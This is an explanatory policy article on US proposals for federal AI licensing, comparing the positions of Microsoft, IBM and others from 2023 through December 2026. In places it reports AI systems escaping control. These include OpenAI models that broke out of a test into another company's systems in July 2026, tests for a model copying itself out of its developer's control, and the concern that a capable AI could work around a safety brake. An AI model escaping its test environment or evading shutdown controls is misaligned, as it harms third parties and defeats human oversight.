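# Microsoft, Google and IBM on a federal AI licensing agency

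## What would a federal AI licensing agency do, and has Congress created one?

A federal AI licensing agency is a proposed US government body that would decide which companies may train or release the most capable AI models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for one at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. IBM argued against the idea at the same hearing, Microsoft endorsed it later that month, and Google preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. As of 4 December 2026, Congress has not created the agency. There are three serious proposals for frontier AI law, one of which would require federal approval before an advanced model could be released.

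### Licences and weaker tools

Under a licensing regime, a company needs a government permit to train or release frontier models, the few most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The government can refuse or withdraw the permit. The United States already regulates new drugs this way. A company cannot sell one until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, even if nobody has shown the drug to be harmful.

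A disclosure duty is much lighter than a licensing requirement because the developer must publish certain facts but doesn't need the government's approval to release the model. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of roughly this type, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the California and New York measures, then still bills, would make large developers publish documents explaining how they assess and reduce risk and how they secure their models. A developer can comply with a pure disclosure duty by publishing its safety plan, even if the plan is mediocre.

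In an audit, an outsider checks the developer's work. The auditor may find that the company ignored its own plan, but that finding doesn't stop the company unless another rule attaches a consequence to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, pressed this point in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders that many others co-signed. The group wanted mandatory, independent audits, with the standards set by the government rather than the companies (ARI, 2026).

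The tool most easily confused with a licence is a power to block a model after review, which lets officials stop a release they judge too dangerous. If officials don't act, perhaps because they are overworked, a model that needs a licence is held up, whereas under a blocking power the developer may go ahead until told to stop. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that the model is safe enough, while an official issuing a blocking order has to show that it isn't.

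All of these tools can apply to models, but a legislature can also choose to regulate uses. Suppose a developer trains a frontier model, which a bank then uses to help decide mortgage applications and an electric utility uses to control part of the grid. A law that regulates models would apply to the developer even before the bank or the utility signed a contract. If the law regulated uses instead, it would apply to the bank as a lender and the utility as a grid operator, and would require little of the developer.

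Regulating uses of AI is attractive because the harm from a biased mortgage decision has little in common with the harm from a blackout, and bank supervisors know things about lending that an AI agency would have to learn. But a model can do damage before it has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and into another company's systems, which no rule about mortgages or power grids would have covered. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that members of the House responded within days with a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

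Congress must also decide how far a federal rule should override state laws, which is called preemption. It can set a minimum standard and leave states free to demand more, or it can bar states from adding anything. Much of the fighting over AI bills since 2025 has been about preemption rather than licences.

### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that heard testimony from Altman. He opened the hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. At first he suggested only that companies test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, perhaps with scorecards resembling nutrition labels.

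Altman went further, though his prepared remarks were cautious. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the printed record of the hearing, he said the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities". When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses for concrete rules, Altman was blunter and said he would form a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards with tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, and independent audits against those standards to provide the evidence for licensing decisions.

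A capability threshold is a poor guide to who needs permission to begin training, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Legislators have therefore often turned to a compute threshold, which covers a model if the computation used to train it exceeds a set amount. A developer can work out how much computation it will use before training begins. But as training methods improve, a later model may reach the same abilities with less computation.

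Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the industry, testified at the same hearing. He summed up the large companies' preferred plan as "Trust us" and asked for independent scientists to examine systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial. Answering Kennedy, he proposed a safety review modelled on the FDA's, plus an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. Marcus was concerned with products that reach a hundred million people, whereas Altman was concerned with what the most capable models can do. A popular but weak chatbot would therefore need Marcus's review but not Altman's licence, and a powerful model that a company kept for its own staff might need the licence but not the review.

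Senators of both parties liked the idea of an agency. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear reactors, which need a licence, and thought an agency would be nimbler than Congress. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said he had concluded that Congress had to create one. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and asked for rules on particular uses of AI. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, feared that the industry would capture its regulator and asked why Congress should not simply let injured people sue. Blumenthal warned that companies would easily outmanoeuvre an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Both men had come to favour licensing by September 2023, when they published a joint framework centred on an independent licensing body.

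### Federal action from 2025 to autumn 2026

Congress did not pass a licensing law. The think tank CSIS wrote in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the political climate changed sharply after 2023. It said that the federal government opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, and that the remaining consensus was in favor of published safety frameworks.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, without any federal rules to replace them. Senate rules keep non-budget matters out of such bills, so the Senate Commerce Committee made observing the moratorium a condition of receiving money from a federal broadband programme, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

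Hawley and Blumenthal took the opposite approach that September with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Department of Energy would test advanced systems, and developers could not release a system commercially until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). This requirement is close to a licence. The bill would also require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the plan could recommend formal licensing or a new agency. Congress has not enacted the bill.

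In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a single national framework. In March 2026 the White House followed with a legislative framework in which it advised Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing agencies and industry standards.

In April, Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities were well beyond those of earlier systems. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in the administration's statements and actions to that announcement, after months in which officials had dismissed national-security worries about AI. In June, Trump signed another executive order, which set up voluntary federal review of models before release but did not require licenses. But the same month, the administration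 used export controls against Anthropic's models. Export law was written for goods and technology crossing borders and contains no general safety test for AI, but a developer that has seen officials use it this way has good reason to cooperate with a nominally voluntary review.

The executive branch has since moved further without Congress. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that it unveiled a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By early December, the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

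The main House effort began on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. The draft would have written the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, into statute, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that had already brought Trahan significant pushback, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper read the draft as leaving in place laws of general applicability and rules on models after deployment, so state laws on companion chatbots would survive but the frontier-developer laws might not. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal safety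 framework yet proposed, but that as written it was worse than nothing because of what it took from the states.

Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later substantial modifications, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The largest developers would undergo continuing assessment by "independent verification organizations", private bodies holding a federal licence. Developers would not need a licence themselves and could release a new model without asking permission. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the summary on the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The bill would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk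 disclosure for frontier models, as Policy Gradients explained in an otherwise admiring review.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and preempt state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that is mainly meant to ban superintelligence permanently but would also establish a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

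### The three proposals pending in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills as of 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, unlike the moratorium the House passed in 2025.

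The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the only bill that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues add that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, although that system began as voluntary. The approval they describe applies to release, so the bill looks narrower than Altman's 2023 request, which also covered development.

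The SAFE AI Act is in several respects the tougher proposal. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The scheme is close to a permit system, because every model would have to meet a standard and officials would be on the premises to check. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, stressed civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" and did not describe the proposal as licensing. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power would take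 effect almost immediately.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the furthest from a licence. It contains no binding federal safety standards and, like MONITOR, relies on independent verification organizations for testing. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill's main additions since July are the federal floor and a new category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that build their own successors.

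Whoever does the testing will need staff, which worried Blumenthal in 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques a separate blueprint that would require models to go through CAISI, and argues that this requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. The institute suggests that, with about five frontier labs to cover, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. That favours SAFE's design over the other two, provided that Congress funds it.

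Under MONITOR, the developer in the mortgage and grid example would have to wait for approval before selling to the bank or the utility. Under SAFE, federal evaluators would evaluate the model before the developer's own staff could use it. Under FRONTIER, the developer would be subject to a private verifier and could be ordered to stop.

None of this is law, and any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses when the new Congress convenes. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so either Trump would have to accept a licensing law or many Republicans would have to vote for it. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, and the other two current proposals have none.

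## What did Microsoft propose to license, and does it still want licences?

In May 2023 Microsoft proposed that a new US government agency license the most capable AI models and the datacenters that train and run them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, repeated the request to the Senate that September. From late 2024 the company talked more about keeping regulation light. By October 2026 Smith was again raising the idea of government checks on frontier models before release, though press accounts don't quote him asking for a licence or a new agency.

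### The three layers of the 2023 Blueprint

Microsoft set out its licensing proposal in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023), a policy paper released nine days after Altman's testimony. The proposal describes AI as a stack, as software firms describe their own products. Applications such as ChatGPT are at the top, trained models such as GPT-4 are beneath them, and datacenters are at the bottom. Microsoft argued that the law should put different duties on whoever runs each layer.

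Microsoft thought existing law was enough for AI applications in many areas. A bank may not discriminate by race or gender when it approves mortgages, even if software helps it decide. Microsoft wanted regulators to become better at applying the laws they had. The FDA, for instance, would need experts who could judge the use of AI in clinical trials, and the Federal Aviation Administration would need people who understood how aircraft makers were using it. Microsoft quoted a Google white paper with approval on this point.

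Microsoft treated models differently because their own developers could not fully predict them. It admitted that, despite rigorous testing, it had sometimes learned the limits of a model's abilities only through a controlled release to users. It also doubted that society should depend on developers' self-restraint, since some would underestimate the dangers and others would use AI as a weapon. It therefore endorsed Altman's call for licensing and backed a new regulator to license only a small number of "highly capable" models.

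A developer seeking a licence would notify the government before a large training run and assess the model for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities. The developer's own staff and outside experts would test the model extensively before release, with several checkpoints. How widely the developer could deploy the model would depend on the assessed risk and on how well users, regulators and others could manage any remaining risk. After release, the developer would keep monitoring the model to make sure the guardrails worked and people stayed in control. It would also have to tell the regulator promptly about anything that mattered for safety.

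The most distinctive part of the plan is its bottom layer, which would license datacenter operators. Frontier models need so much specialised hardware that datacenters are a practical place to enforce the rules. Microsoft gave the example of the supercomputer it had built in Iowa for OpenAI, with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 advanced graphics chips. To get a licence, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly for export-control compliance.

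The operator would then have continuing duties to protect models from attack, share intelligence about threats with the developer and the regulator, and, in sensitive cases, identify who was using a model. It could also help officials confirm that a developer held the right licences, and Microsoft suggested that it might report any use of computing power large enough to be a major training run.

That last suggestion would provide much of the enforcement. A developer that ignored the licensing rules would still need a datacenter to train its model, and the datacenter's operator would tell the regulator. The check is weaker when the developer owns the datacenter, which Microsoft's plan allowed as long as the facility met the standards, because the company would then be reporting on itself.

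Microsoft also had a business interest in this layer, because it rents out computing power and could expect to hold one of the licences. It answered that developers would have several licensed vendors to choose from. The broader charge that licences protect large incumbents was central to IBM's case against them.

### A compute threshold first, capabilities later

Microsoft did not specify a numerical threshold for separating highly capable models from the rest. It called training compute a workable but imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and said it was unlikely to remain useful as training became more efficient.

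A threshold based on capabilities would avoid this problem. Regulators would list the abilities that matter for safety and security, or that are breakthroughs they need to understand before anyone goes further. A model with those abilities would need a licence, however little compute its developer had used to train it. But in 2023 there was no agreed list of these abilities, and no agreed tests for them. Microsoft proposed starting with compute as the best option available and moving to capabilities "in short order".

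A capability threshold probably couldn't replace the compute threshold entirely. Microsoft's plan required notice before a large training run, so the regulator would still need a compute threshold to define "large". The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, more than three years later, still used one.

### Safety brakes and KY3C

Microsoft wanted additional rules for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water systems and traffic. It compared them to the brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854, which stopped his elevator from falling after he cut its cable. A safety brake for AI would disengage a system that started behaving in unintended ways.

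The government would decide which systems needed a brake. Microsoft suggested starting with those that affect large networks, process or direct physical inputs and outputs, operate at least partly on their own, and could cause large-scale harm. An electric utility's customer-service chatbot would not qualify. Developers would have to build the brake into systems that did, and operators would have to test it regularly. These systems could run only in a licensed datacenter with a separate means of intervening in case the first brake failed. A utility could qualify for that licence itself instead of renting from a cloud company.

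Microsoft itself raised the worry that a sufficiently capable AI would work around the brake. It replied that outside experts from the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found neither capable enough to evade human oversight or become hard to shut down. This was reassuring about the models of 2023, but it had little to do with whether the brakes would work. The reply has looked dated since OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026. The second brake is a better answer if the AI can't reach it, but Microsoft didn't explain how an operator would guarantee that.

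The paper also introduced "KY3C", an adaptation of the "know your customer" rules that make banks verify who their clients are and watch for suspicious transactions. The three Cs are cloud, customer and content:

- A developer of a powerful model would have to know its cloud, which in practice meant using a licensed datacenter.
- In sensitive cases, whichever company dealt directly with a customer would have to know who that customer was. This could be the developer, the application provider or the cloud operator.
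- The public would be able to know the content, through labels on AI-generated video, audio and the like.

The first two are ways of enforcing a licensing regime. Labelling has much less to do with licences, and Congress could require it without creating an agency. Microsoft left open who should collect and keep customers' data.

### How the scheme would treat the developer, the bank and the utility

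In the earlier example, a bank uses a developer's frontier model for mortgage decisions and a utility uses it to control part of the grid. The developer would notify the new agency, then train the model in a licensed datacenter, then assess and test it. It could release the model only for the uses its licence permitted.

The bank would not need an AI licence. Bank supervisors would continue to enforce existing lending laws, and the bank would have to make sure the model didn't lead it to discriminate. The developer's licence would not be a defence, because passing tests for dangerous capabilities is little evidence that a bank's mortgage decisions are fair.

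The utility would face far more new regulation than the bank. If the government designated its grid system as high-risk, the utility would have to test the system as it would be used, show that people could stop it, and run it in a licensed datacenter. Microsoft's plan therefore regulates models based on what they can do, and also regulates one class of uses.

### The hearing of 12 September 2023

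Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework shortly before Smith testified to their subcommittee. According to GeekWire, the framework would create an independent oversight body and require companies that develop AI for "high risk" applications to register and obtain licences. In his opening statement (Miller 2023, *Transcript*), Blumenthal also called for transparency requirements, measures to keep foreign adversaries from exploiting AI, and liability for companies whose products violate privacy or civil rights. He wanted both private lawsuits and federal enforcement, and hoped for legislation by the end of the year.

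In his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) supported the framework and its licensing regime. He argued that the risks of frontier models were too important, and their potential impacts too unknowable, for self-regulation alone. He also hoped that countries would recognise one another's safety evaluations, as they do for aircraft, so that a plane can fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. But he warned that Congress would have to think hard about how licensing would affect open-source models, which outsiders can download and run.

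That problem is more serious than his brief mention suggests. Microsoft's plan works by keeping powerful models inside licensed datacenters. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with enough hardware can run it anywhere. The Blueprint described moving weights across borders as trivial.

In person, Smith went a little beyond the Blueprint by asking for licences for uses in high-risk scenarios as well as for advanced models. The Blueprint had mostly left uses outside critical infrastructure to existing law. He called a licensing regime "indispensable" in some cases but not sufficient, because other agencies would still have to assess AI in their own fields. For example, he didn't want to move drug approvals out of the FDA.

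He also compared the licence to a driving licence, and then said that a company could not make a model available until it had passed "through that gate". A driving licence covers the driver, who can change cars without asking anyone, while drug approval covers a particular product. If Microsoft meant something like a driving licence, a licensed developer might release several models a year without returning to the agency, whereas a system like drug approval would require approval for each model. The Blueprint refers to a licence to "develop or deploy" a model, which fits the second system better, but it doesn't say whether a major update would need a new licence.

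Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the same hearing that transparency, efforts to reduce bias and ethical principles were vital but "only half measures". Companies could disclose how a harmful system worked and keep selling it. Making a surveillance system equally accurate for everyone would also make it a better tool for controlling people. Hartzog wanted rules on how companies design AI, duties of loyalty and care towards the people affected, and bans on some practices, including predictive policing and emotion recognition.

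Smith agreed that it was no time for half measures. Hartzog mainly criticised the industry-led approach of the time, and a licence that officials can refuse is stronger than a set of principles. But he also warned that companies turn audits, assessments and certifications into box-checking, and Microsoft's licence conditions consist largely of assessments and tests. They would be more than a checklist only if the agency was willing to refuse licences. Hartzog further asked whether some systems should exist at all. Microsoft's scheme hardly addresses that question, because it focuses on whether a developer has made a model safe enough to release.

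William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Smith. He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence science fiction and told the senators that no country, and certainly no company, controlled a choke point in AI development. If he was right about choke points, licensing American datacenters would push some development abroad. Microsoft would presumably reply that the United States should bring allies into the scheme, which was one of the company's stated goals, but then an already ambitious proposal would depend on other governments. Dally was open to licensing AI services in high-risk sectors, so he was objecting to licensing the models.

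### Microsoft's statements from 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 Smith and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published a joint statement with the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that governments should regulate AI only where the benefits outweigh the costs. A licensing regime could pass that test, so the statement didn't formally contradict the Blueprint. But in 2023 Smith had treated uncertainty about the risks as a reason to license, whereas under a strict cost-benefit test that uncertainty counts against licensing, because nobody can say how large the benefits of licensing would be.

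Smith returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 with written testimony (Smith 2025, in *Winning the AI race*) for a hearing mostly about competition with China. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked the witnesses about pausing state AI laws. Smith thought the details needed work but favoured letting the federal government lead, particularly on product safety and pre-release reviews, so he still had such reviews in mind.

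In September 2025 Microsoft supported Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. This support is harder to reconcile with the Blueprint than the 2024 statement is. Microsoft had justified its light treatment of applications on the grounds that existing law would still apply to them, and the bill would let companies seek waivers from some of that law. However, nothing in the bill directly opposes licensing frontier models.

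Licensing was not a prominent theme in Smith's own writing in this period either. None of the twelve posts he wrote or co-wrote for Microsoft's policy blog between September 2025 and June 2026 has a title about licences or a federal AI bill. Most concern investments, datacenters and the spread of AI. In February 2026, Hersey (2026) reported in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do* that Smith had told a summit in India that AI firms don't have to wait for legislation before acting responsibly on matters like child safety. Although it concerned different harms, the remark contrasts sharply with his 2023 warning against relying on good judgment and self-restraint.

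Smith's tone changed again that summer, after the administration used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Interviewed for *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* (Nolan, 2026), he complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He thought officials had been right to act on an urgent cybersecurity risk and that frontier models need assessment before release, but said the government had only one tool and needed better ones. He asked for an approach that was sufficient for the job without being heavy-handed.

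Smith was open about the commercial reason, saying that businesses can't plan without rules and that foreign customers won't buy American AI services unless they are confident the supply will continue. A statute with published criteria would suit Microsoft better than leaving officials to improvise, even if it gave those officials more power. This is a good argument for clear rules, which either a licensing regime or a narrower power to block dangerous models could provide.

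Other statements in July favoured narrow rules. Microsoft joined Nvidia, Meta and more than 20 other technology companies in a letter urging policymakers to avoid broad restrictions on open-weight models (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). The letter is consistent with Smith's concern about open source in 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep the most powerful models in licensed datacenters. BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, asked for a single national standard and for frontier rules aimed at "material national security risks". A trade association's position is a compromise among its members, so it is weak evidence of what Microsoft would accept on its own.

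By September, Nadella supported deliberate pacing of AI development, stronger safeguards, and governance that extended beyond a few companies, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he proposed such a brake as one of seven rules for companies running AI models. He presented it as advice to businesses on managing their own systems, not as a proposal for legislation.

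Smith did ask for legal requirements in a BBC interview that October, saying that milk and washing machines face more safety rules than AI. He wanted an emergency brake on any AI that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices, both at the company running the model and in the cloud infrastructure underneath, according to *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026). This extends the two-layer brake of 2023 to more machines. He also wanted companies to have to write incident reports and tell victims when an AI agent breaks into someone's systems, much as they must after a data breach.

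Smith considered evaluation of frontier models before release the most important measure, but accounts differ on whether he wanted government sign-off. Constantin's summary says he did, but her fuller description treats "whether" government evaluators should sign off models as a question. The Reuters report in Geo News' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026) refers to independent evaluators able to vet new developments. Requiring a government evaluator's sign-off before release would amount to licensing, whatever Smith calls it, while an evaluator that could only test and report would be closer to an auditor.

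His choice of Britain to lead the effort doesn't show whether Microsoft still wants licences. He praised the technical ability of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release under voluntary agreements and so can't refuse permission. But he was talking about global rules, and he could admire the institute's testers and still want an American regulator with stronger powers.

On this record, Microsoft has not renounced licensing. It moved away from the idea in 2024 and 2025 and has since returned to several of the controls its licences would have imposed, but without publicly committing to an agency that could refuse permission. It also doesn't appear to have taken a public position on any of the three frontier bills now before Congress. The MONITOR Act is the closest to what Smith requested in 2023, but it is only days old, so Microsoft's silence on it means little so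 far.

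## Why did IBM oppose a licensing agency?

IBM thought Congress should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with existing agencies enforcing the rules in their own fields. It also argued that licences would burden small companies and open-source developers while protecting the leading firms. IBM appears to oppose licences still, as it did in 2023, but it now asks for less regulation of uses too. In May 2026 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, accepted government reviews of AI models as long as they were quick.

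### Precision regulation

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, compared AI to a wrench in her written evidence to the Senate, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023). People use wrenches to build both desks and airplanes, and the rules for airplanes have little to do with wrenches. She asked Congress to regulate AI the same way, by setting rules for particular uses according to their risk, which IBM calls precision regulation.

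Congress would first define the high-risk uses, based partly on how severe and how likely the harm could be. A chatbot that recommends restaurants would face light rules, while a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job would face strict ones. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and whether they could reach a human instead. For riskier uses, companies would also have to carry out impact assessments that test the system for bias and other effects on the public, and attest that they had done so. They would have to keep testing some systems, such as those the police use, after they went into service.

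Montgomery also wanted developers to disclose how they built a model, how it performed and what data they trained it on. She didn't limit that duty to high-risk uses, so her version of precision regulation included some rules on the technology itself. But she opposed licences, and called it "a serious error" to respond to generative AI by regulating models apart from their applications.

IBM had called for "precision regulation" before Altman proposed a licensing agency. The company used the phrase in *“Precision Regulation” and Facial Recognition*, and in January 2020 Hagemann and Leclerc (2020), who ran its policy group, applied it to AI generally in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted every company that provided or owned an AI system to assess its potential for harm, and to keep auditable records for high-risk uses. They were less strict on bias testing than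 Montgomery would later be. They thought agreed standards could address bias without new AI-specific requirements, and suggested giving companies that followed them some protection from liability.

### Montgomery's answers to the senators

Lindsey Graham asked Montgomery whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, and she said, "I don't think so." He then asked whether companies should need a licence to produce these tools, and she replied "some of them, potentially, yes", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He moved on as she was trying to return to defining risks. Although Montgomery had left some room for licences, IBM rejected them that autumn.

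Her main reason, she told Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, was that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and she didn't want to slow down action on present harms. Coons objected that those regulators lacked resources and many of the powers they needed, and she agreed.

Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars, and asked whether she could imagine needing a nimble agency for AI too. "Oh, absolutely," she said. He then asked whether Congress should work out the right agency. She said that it should have the skills and resources to regulate uses and understand emerging risks, and ended with "So, yes." This is hard to reconcile with her answer to Graham, unless she meant a body that would only monitor and advise.

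She proposed roughly that the following week in *Why a single AI regulator just won't work* (2023), an opinion article in The Hill. She wrote that Congress should make "every agency an AI agency" by giving existing regulators the money and staff to understand AI. The road-safety regulator would handle self-driving cars, for instance, because it already knows how to regulate cars. An AI Center of Competence, housed in the White House science office or the General Services Administration, would advise the agencies but have no regulatory power. She also wanted a law giving people rights over their data and over important decisions that AI influences.

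Montgomery argued that a new regulator would take years to create and would know nothing about industries such as railroads. This is a good argument against an agency that oversees every use of AI. But Altman had asked for an agency to license the most capable models. Its staff wouldn't need to know about railroads, but they would need to know how to test models, and the railroad regulator lacks that expertise. Montgomery's advisory centre could supply that expertise but would have no power to act on its findings.

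In her written answers of 5 June, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), she added that federal law should preempt state laws on similar concerns, and that agencies should enforce it without a private right of action, a new right for injured people to sue. At the hearing, she had replied "that's exactly right" when Blumenthal said the duty of care she favoured fitted the idea of a private right of action. In the written answers, she also told Durbin, the committee's chairman, that existing common law could mostly settle who was liable for harm from AI. IBM thus supported liability in principle but opposed the new right to sue that Hawley had proposed.

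### How the scheme would treat the developer, the bank and the utility

Of the three parties in the running example, the bank would face the strictest rules under IBM's scheme, because credit is one of IBM's standard examples of a high-risk use. The bank would have to test the model for bias, assess its effect on applicants and tell them that AI was involved. Bank supervisors would enforce these rules. If the bank discriminated, it couldn't blame the model, and Montgomery told the Senate that AI "is not a shield".

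The utility's position is less clear. A blackout could do enormous harm, so the grid system ought to count as high-risk by Montgomery's test, and the utility's existing regulators would then oversee it. But her examples of high-risk uses were mostly decisions about individuals. IBM's February 2025 comments to the White House, *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, later made this emphasis explicit, advising that risk be judged by "consequential decisions" that affect what a consumer is given or denied. Software that balances the load on a grid doesn't obviously make such decisions. Montgomery's testimony also had no equivalent of Microsoft's safety brake.

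The developer would have to disclose facts about the model and its training data, and courts could hold it responsible for harm under existing law. It wouldn't need permission to train or release the model.

### Hirono's objection

Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that regulating AI by its uses would work for a general-purpose tool. She told Montgomery that the same AI can write a joke or produce material for election fraud, and that she didn't see how a "use model" would distinguish between them. She thought Congress would need to do "a heck of a lot more". Hirono's time ran out before Montgomery could answer.

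IBM's best reply is that the law can regulate uses, so nobody has to classify the tool. It can ignore a low-risk use, such as writing jokes, and regulate a high-risk one, such as influencing elections. Montgomery had already told Coons that any algorithm used in elections should come with disclosures about its data and performance. *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, by Montgomery, Rossi and New, asks policymakers to focus on deployers, the companies that put a model to use, when assigning duties. A deployer usually knows what its system is for, while a developer may have thousands of customers it knows little about.

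This works for the bank, which uses a general model for one task. The company running a public chatbot also counts as a deployer, but its users might ask for almost anything, so assessing the risks would amount to assessing the model itself. The person planning election fraud won't file an impact assessment, and if he runs an open model on his own computer, a regulator has no other deployer to deal with.

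IBM's scheme offers even less protection before a model has any users, as in the OpenAI breakout of July 2026. A rule on uses also wouldn't stop someone from stealing a model's weights during development. Courts could deal with some of the damage afterwards, but a developer may not be able to pay for a very large disaster, and a lawsuit wouldn't undo it.

In 2025 IBM conceded that foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build applications on, might need new forms of regulation "at some point", but it thought there was still too little evidence of danger. It cited a 2024 RAND report which, by IBM's account, found that leading models gave would-be biological attackers nothing they couldn't get from a simple Google search. That was a reasonable case for waiting, but it depended on what models could do at the time, more than a year before Anthropic announced Mythos. Hirono was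 right that rules on how AI is used are not enough for frontier models, though Congress could fill the gap with mandatory testing or a power to block releases instead of a licence.

### Whether licences protect incumbents

IBM predicted that licences would raise costs, disadvantage smaller companies and open-source developers, and "cement the market power of a few players". It also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. "We should not create a licensing regime for AI," it wrote in *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI*, a statement that Inquirer Business published in October 2023 and IT-Online also carried. IBM wanted developers to be held liable for harm instead, for example when a developer's financial algorithm promotes fraud.

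By December, IBM and Meta were openly disagreeing with Google and Microsoft about open models. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, called the effort to raise fears about open-source innovation a "classic regulatory capture approach" (Fortune, 2023).

Supporters of an agency also worried about the burden on small companies. Marcus told the Senate that rules could become so burdensome that only big companies could comply. Altman said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that Congress should leave room for start-ups and open-source work. Microsoft likewise proposed to license only a small number of highly capable models. A start-up that built a mortgage tool on one of them wouldn't need a licence, and neither would most open-source developers. IBM's plan could be more demanding for such firms, because even a small lender would have to do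 an impact assessment if it used AI to decide on credit.

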